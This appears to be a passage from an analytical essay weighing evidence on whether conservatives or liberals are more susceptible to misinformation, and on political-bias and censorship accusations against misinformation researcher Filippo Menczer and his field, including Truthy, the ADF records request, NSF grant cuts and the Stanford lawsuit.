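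"Supply" is a slightly misleading word here, because the study selected stories that had gone viral, and stories go viral because people like and share them. Producers also respond to demand. Clemm von Hohenberg (2023), in *Truth and Bias, Left and Right*, recalls the Macedonian teenagers who settled on writing false stories for Trump supporters because stories aimed at Bernie Sanders's supporters did not work as well. A surplus of right-wing falsehoods may therefore partly reflect greater demand for them.

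Ordinary users have less direct control over the links politicians share. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* reports that the share of Republican politicians' links that went to untrustworthy websites rose from 5.9% in 2016–2018 to 11.3% in 2020–2022, while the share for Democrats stayed below 1%. These figures come from a second database of ratings, which the researchers used to check their initial result from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. A conservative who follows Republican politicians will tend to see more low-quality links than a liberal who follows Democratic ones, even if the two are equally good at spotting falsehoods.

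### Experiments on susceptibility

The cleanest way to remove the effect of supply is to invent the falsehoods. In *Is the Political Right More Credulous?*, Ryan and Aziz (2020) presented two made-up scandals to 2,060 Americans in 2018. In one, Ohio state legislators had taken laundered money from Canadian steel companies. In the other, a Wisconsin prosecutor had conspired to suppress evidence that a wealthy donor was a paedophile. Ryan and Aziz randomly assigned each respondent to a version that blamed Democrats in Ohio and Republicans in Wisconsin, or to one that reversed the parties.

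Democrats and Republicans were both more willing to believe the worst of their opponents, by almost the same amount. The experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected a difference of 0.05 on a belief scale from 0 to 1. When Ryan and Aziz repeated it in 2019, Democrats' beliefs were, if anything, more partisan than Republicans'. Ryan and Aziz stress that false beliefs may still be more common on one side, and that people may share things they do not believe.

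A much larger body of evidence seems to point the other way. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled 31 American experiments in which 11,561 people judged whether news headlines were true or false. Republicans were clearly worse at telling them apart, scoring 0.42 lower on a statistical measure of this ability, on which the average score was 1.19.

These results are compatible because they concern different things. Ryan and Aziz measured how far party loyalty sways belief, but they used only false claims, so they could not measure discernment, the ability to tell true claims from false ones. Sultan and colleagues measured both, and they also found no credible difference between Democrats and Republicans in the effect of party loyalty. The disagreement is about discernment, where the choice of headlines matters a great deal.

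Clemm von Hohenberg showed how much the gap depends on the choice of headlines by resampling those used in a widely cited earlier experiment. That experiment used 24 headlines and found Democrats more discerning. In 500 random subsets of 16 headlines, each equally balanced between true and false and between left and right, Democrats were significantly more discerning in only 49%.

To avoid handpicking, Clemm von Hohenberg drew 80 news items at random from Google News and three fact-checking sites, and asked 1,393 Americans to rate the accuracy of eight each on a scale from 0 to 6. The most liberal respondents rated true items 1.13 points more accurate than false ones, while the most conservative rated them only 0.6 points more accurate. Liberals, however, were more swayed by whether the news suited them. The false items leaned right, and when Clemm von Hohenberg balanced the items politically,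 both differences tended to disappear.

*Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* (Dobbs, DeGutis and colleagues, 2023) found that Democrats were more discerning even with a balanced set of 64 headlines, 16 for each combination of true or false and pro-Democratic or pro-Republican. Their lead was larger on the headlines that favoured Republicans. Because each person judged all 64, Dobbs and colleagues could measure individual ability more precisely than Clemm von Hohenberg could with eight items. Clemm von Hohenberg's random sample, however, is probably more representative of the news people might see. A modest gap in discernment seems likely on this evidence, but nobody can yet estimate its size reliably.

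The type of falsehood may matter too. Julia Aspernäs's doctoral thesis found that people on the right were more likely to accept conspiracy theories but not other kinds of misinformation (Linköping University, 2025).

Rater bias can also re-enter through the choice of headlines, because experimenters take most of their false headlines from fact-checking organisations. Clemm von Hohenberg concedes that some bias in what fact-checkers choose to examine is probably unavoidable. Balancing the headlines by party equalises the number of falsehoods from each side, but one side's could still be more plausible than the other's. Ryan and Aziz avoided this problem by putting both parties into the same invented stories.

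The 2021 study found that strong partisans on the left shared more low-quality links than moderates, but Dobbs and colleagues found that strong Democrats were more discerning than weak Democrats. Strong Republicans were less discerning than weak ones, as the 2021 study might lead one to expect. The very different samples may explain the conflict, since Dobbs and colleagues studied paid survey participants and the 2021 study used unusually busy Twitter accounts. It is also possible that strong left-wing partisans share slanted material without being easily fooled, in which case the "extreme bias" label would account for much of their apparent vulnerability.

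## Charges of political bias against Menczer and his field

Critics, most of them conservative, charge that the politics of Menczer and other misinformation researchers shape their findings, and that their work helps governments and platforms silence people. Critics often make both charges at once, but each needs its own evidence, because whether a study is biased does not determine whether it influences moderation or helps anyone censor.

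### Truthy and the House inquiry

Both charges go back to Truthy, a project that Menczer's research centre began around 2010 to study how memes (hashtags, phrases or links) spread on Twitter. One aim was to detect "astroturf", coordinated or fake accounts that imitate a grassroots movement. In July 2011 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, approved a grant of about $920,000 for the work.

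On 25 August 2014 the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, ran the headline "Feds creating database to track 'hate speech' on Twitter". Physics Today's *Media furor confronts NSF-funded study of social-media dynamics* (2014) recounts that the story contrasted Truthy's claim to be non-partisan with Menczer's support for progressive groups such as MoveOn and Barack Obama's Organizing for Action. Menczer had made that support public himself. A Fox News analyst then complained that Truthy classed #foxnews and #patriots as far right but #democrats as centrist.

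Lamar Smith, the Texas Republican who chaired the House science committee, announced an inquiry in October. In his statement, published by the committee, he called the NSF "out of touch and out of control". On 10 November he demanded all the agency's records on the grant. In a second committee statement, he said the researchers had proposed "to develop standards for online political speech" and had built a website that "targeted conservative political comments". He added that platforms had closed several accounts that Truthy had highlighted, "whether by amazing coincidence or on purpose".

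The critics' best evidence was a 2012 book chapter Menczer co-wrote about tweets from the weeks before the 2010 midterm elections. The Washington Free Beacon quoted its statement that the team had identified several suspicious memes, "resulting in many of the accounts involved being suspended by Twitter". The examples the Free Beacon quoted were all conservative. One account, @PeaceKaren_25, had tweeted in support of the Republican politician John Boehner over 10,000 times in four months, and a second account retweeted everything it posted. Another example was C. Steven Tucker, a health insurance broker who had posted over 41,000 tweets from two accounts. The team had also followed a progressive hashtag, but according to the Free Beacon the chapter gave no example of a suspended liberal account.

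Menczer's research centre, the Center for Complex Networks and Systems Research, responded in *The Truth about Truthy* (2014) that the project was neither partisan nor a mechanism for terminating accounts. Its algorithms analysed how messages spread without considering their politics, much as a mail filter can flag an email sent to a million addresses as probable spam without knowing whether it is true. Indiana University issued a statement in support. Five computing societies, including the Association for Computing Machinery, wrote to the committee expressing concern that critics had mischaracterised the research.

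These replies are convincing about the project's purpose but less so on some details. Using a second account to echo the first is manipulative whoever does it and whatever one thinks of Boehner. Tucker is a harder case because he was a real person who tweeted a lot. Menczer also told a journalist "We don't have a database", although the chapter mentions 600,000 tweets "entered in our database for analysis". He was probably denying that he had the hate-speech database described in the headline, but taken literally his statement was wrong.

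The lack of liberal examples is ambiguous in the same way as unequal suspension totals. The team may have looked harder at conservatives, or conservatives may have done more of this in 2010. Smith's complaint about the grant also has a timing problem, because the tweets in the chapter date from September and October 2010, before the NSF had approved the money.

The Center's timeline of the dispute ends on 25 November 2014, when two Democrats on the committee wrote to Smith in response to his accusations. It records no finding by the committee.

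In 2014 the Center insisted that Truthy was not "a way to define 'misinformation'". That part of its defence does not cover Menczer's 2021 study, which relies on a definition based on people's judgments of websites. A critic who questions the judges' politics therefore has a better case against that study than against Truthy.

### The 2025 records request

The censorship charge was raised again on 29 January 2025, when Alliance Defending Freedom (ADF), a Christian conservative legal group, asked Indiana University for ten categories of records about the Observatory. ADF's *Public Records Request* (2025) names eight people, including Menczer, and covers records from January 2020 onward. ADF asked for their correspondence with federal officials and with the staff of Meta, Google, Twitter and other platforms, every record that mentioned the NSF or the Knight Foundation, and the results of searches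 for terms such as "free speech" and "First Amendment".

Alliance Defending Freedom (ADF) also sent requests to four other public universities. In its announcement, *ADF presses five major universities for records on government censorship* (2025), an ADF lawyer said that the Biden administration's "censorship regime" had "included funding censorship tools created by these public universities". The announcement's only specific example is from the University of Michigan, where, according to a House subcommittee, officials had pitched an AI tool to the NSF as a way of "externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship". Michigan should explain that phrase, but it is not evidence about Indiana.

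Mathew Hoffmann, the ADF lawyer who signed the request, made a weaker claim to the Indiana Daily Student, saying that such tools "could then be deployed in the future by the government against disfavored views". The newspaper's article *IU latest in string of conservative group investigations on alleged 'censorship-industrial complex'* notes that he gave no evidence that the tools were capable of this.

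The Observatory on Social Media (2025) published its answer on 5 March, arguing that the public has a right to know when deceptive actors manipulate what people see online. According to Just Security's *Academic Misinformation Researchers are Still Under Attack*, an article that sides firmly with the researchers, the answer also made three specific points:

- Content moderation is not censorship. A fact-checking label, for example, stops nobody from speaking.
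- The Observatory does not work with governments or platforms on moderation, whether in setting the rules or in applying them.
- Funding agencies such as the NSF do not direct the research or dictate its findings.

A label is the easiest example of moderation to defend, but moderation also includes removal and suspension, which do stop people from speaking on that platform. Whether this counts as censorship when a private company does it by choice depends partly on how the word is defined. The more serious question is whether officials pressed the company to do it.

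The denial of collaboration is compatible with the 2021 paper, because giving public advice is different from taking part in decisions. But the paper advised platforms not to aim for political balance and suggested a role for government in setting guidelines. Anyone who fears officials deciding what people may say online has more reason to worry about that suggestion than about anything ADF offered on Indiana. Menczer (2025) wrote in a November post that he considers the fight against disinformation "necessary to protect speech".

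As for funding, an agency can leave findings alone and still shape a field by choosing which questions to pay for.

The university twice asked ADF to narrow its request. ADF did so once, then filed a complaint in April 2025. In *Complaint 25-FC-077*, the Indiana Public Access Counselor found that the university had broken no law, because a request for emails should identify the sender, the recipient, the period and the subject or search terms. ADF had still received no records by then. (The opinion is dated 9 January 2025 but describes events of November 2025, so it is evidently from 2026.) The opinion is advisory and concerns how specific a request must be, not the Observatory's conduct.

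### Cancelled grants and a failed lawsuit

In April 2025 the NSF adopted a version of the censorship charge as policy, announcing that studies of misinformation were no longer a priority because they could interfere with Americans' "constitutionally protected speech rights". Within days it had cancelled more than 400 grants, according to *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards* (Miller and Zimmer, 2025). A programme director at the agency told Miller and Zimmer that most came from its divisions for science education and equity, so misinformation research was probably a minority. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder lost an AI literacy grant and suspected that the reason was the word "misinformation" in its summary.

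The stated reason is weak as it stands, because studying what people post does not prevent them from posting it. An objection to paying for tools that platforms or officials could use to remove posts would be easier to understand. The Observatory on Social Media's *Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) mentions "a difficult funding environment" and researchers "being targeted for the work they do".

A lawsuit against researchers at other institutions tested the censorship charge better, because the plaintiffs could demand documents. America First Legal, a group founded by Donald Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, sued in May 2023 on behalf of Jim Hoft, who runs the website Gateway Pundit, and Jill Hines, an activist against Covid-19 restrictions. The defendants included Stanford University, Alex Stamos and Renée DiResta of its Internet Observatory, and Kate Starbird of the University of Washington.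 They had worked on the Election Integrity Partnership, which tracked rumours about voting in 2020 and sometimes alerted platforms to posts. In their complaint, the plaintiffs called the research "probably the largest mass-surveillance and mass-censorship program in American history".

Judge Terry Doughty dismissed the case on 1 July 2026. He had been highly receptive to claims of government censorship in an earlier case, but Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (2026) reports that here he found that "no one placed anything on Facebook's radar" about Hines. Hoft's website did appear in 19 of the partnership's case files, some of which the researchers had passed to platforms. DiResta's *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (2026) adds that platforms took no action on about two-thirds of the cases the partnership sent them, and that most of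 the action they took was labelling. DiResta writes as a defendant and Techdirt is openly hostile to the suit, but both quote the ruling directly.

Hines appealed and lost on 24 November. The appeal judges held that she had not traced her injury to Stanford or Stamos and so had no standing to sue. They also wrote that the partnership's members "sometimes recommended actions to social-media platforms", as quoted in *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (DiResta, 2026). The ruling did not settle whether academics ought to recommend action against lawful posts. Stanford still spent millions on its defence, and it closed its Internet Observatory under pressure from lawsuits and subpoenas.

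### The politics of the field

The bias charge has better support than the censorship charge, at least as a claim about researchers' own politics. Altay, Berriche and colleagues (2023) questioned 150 academics in the winter of 2022–23 for *A survey of expert views on misinformation*. According to the survey's demographic appendix, 126 placed themselves left of centre, 15 in the centre and 7 slightly to the right. Nobody chose "fairly" or "very" right-wing. The sample was not random, since the survey recruited partly through a French network and by asking experts to recommend others, and only 43 respondents were from the United States. But recruitment alone cannot explain the 18-to-1 ratio of left to right.

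The experts' answers do not always suit the left. Only 40% agreed that misinformation had played a decisive role in the 2016 election, which many Democrats would have liked to believe, and 73% of the political scientists disagreed. The experts were more united on policy, where 80% favoured content moderation and 73% favoured removing prominent spreaders of misinformation from platforms.

The researchers also disagreed about what counts as misinformation. Most included conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, but 64% of psychologists and only 23% of political scientists included hyperpartisan headlines. For clickbait, the figures were 65% of computational scientists and 22% of political scientists. This matters for the 2021 study because "extreme bias" was the most common label in its data and "clickbait" was another, and many political scientists would not call such material misinformation.

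Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad (2024) make a scholarly version of the bias charge in *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation*. They argue that without a reliable way to establish what is false, "misinformation" can mean whatever its researchers find objectionable. A finding about who believes misinformation would then be a finding about who disagrees with the researchers. They include their own earlier work in this criticism, and they recommend more literal descriptions, such as information from outlets that rating agencies disfavour.

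The main result of the 2021 study still holds when restated that way, as strong partisans sharing more links to websites that Melissa Zimdars and others judged unreliable. This is exactly what Nikolov and colleagues measured. The restatement weakens their policy advice more, because a rule against websites that some raters distrust is much harder to defend than a rule against falsehood.

Uscinski and colleagues overstate the point when they write that nobody would believe an "unambiguously false" claim. A claim can be plainly false to anyone who checks it and still fool people who don't. The difficulty they describe is real for slanted or disputed material, but much smaller for an invented news story.

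MercatorNet's *Do conservative misinformation experts exist?* quotes Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, on a dilemma in defining misinformation. If researchers count only clear falsehoods, he argues, misinformation is fairly rare in Western democracies and mostly a symptom of other problems. If they include subtler ways of misleading people, the concept becomes so "expansive, amorphous, and value-laden" that nobody should trust experts to apply it. A 2020 paper, cited in an article republished by the Pulitzer Center, supports the claim that clear falsehoods are rare. It estimated that clearly fabricated news made up 0.15% of Americans' daily media diet.

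Few of the low-quality links in the 2021 study lead to sites labelled "fake news", and the broader labels depend more on judgement. The usual defence of a broad definition is that a narrow one misses most of the harm. An article in Scientific American makes this argument and accepts that studying misleading but not strictly false content is "much more susceptible to charges of bias". A researcher can reasonably accept that risk, but it makes the broad definition a poor basis for penalties.

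### Why politics is a reason to check

Menczer's politics can't make his finding false. They can affect how much a reader should learn from it, and a small calculation shows by how much. Suppose that a reader thinks it equally likely that conservatives do or do not share more misinformation. A neutral researcher would report such a gap 90% of the time if it existed and 10% of the time if it did not. A left-leaning one, who is readier to see it, would report it 95% and 60% of the time. After reading a report of a gap, the reader should believe in it with a probability of:

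- neutral researcher: 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10) = 90%
- left-leaning researcher: 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) = 61%

The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any bias of this kind. The left-leaning researcher's report of a gap is weaker evidence, but it still raises the probability that the gap exists above 50%. The report would be evidence against the gap only if the researcher were more likely to report one when none existed than when one did.

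A second left-leaning team that used the same fact-checkers would add little, because it might repeat the same mistake. This is the main problem with a politically uniform field, and *It's Time to Define Misinformation and Disinformation*, from the right-leaning R Street Institute, sensibly calls for more right-of-centre scholars. Using raters with different politics is a more direct check, and the tests that included Republican raters still found the gap.

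There is little sign that politics distorted the results of the 2021 study, and its one-link requirement even made the partisan gap look smaller. The researchers' values matter more in their advice about balance and government guidelines, because data cannot determine how much wrongful removal is worth accepting to reduce misinformation.
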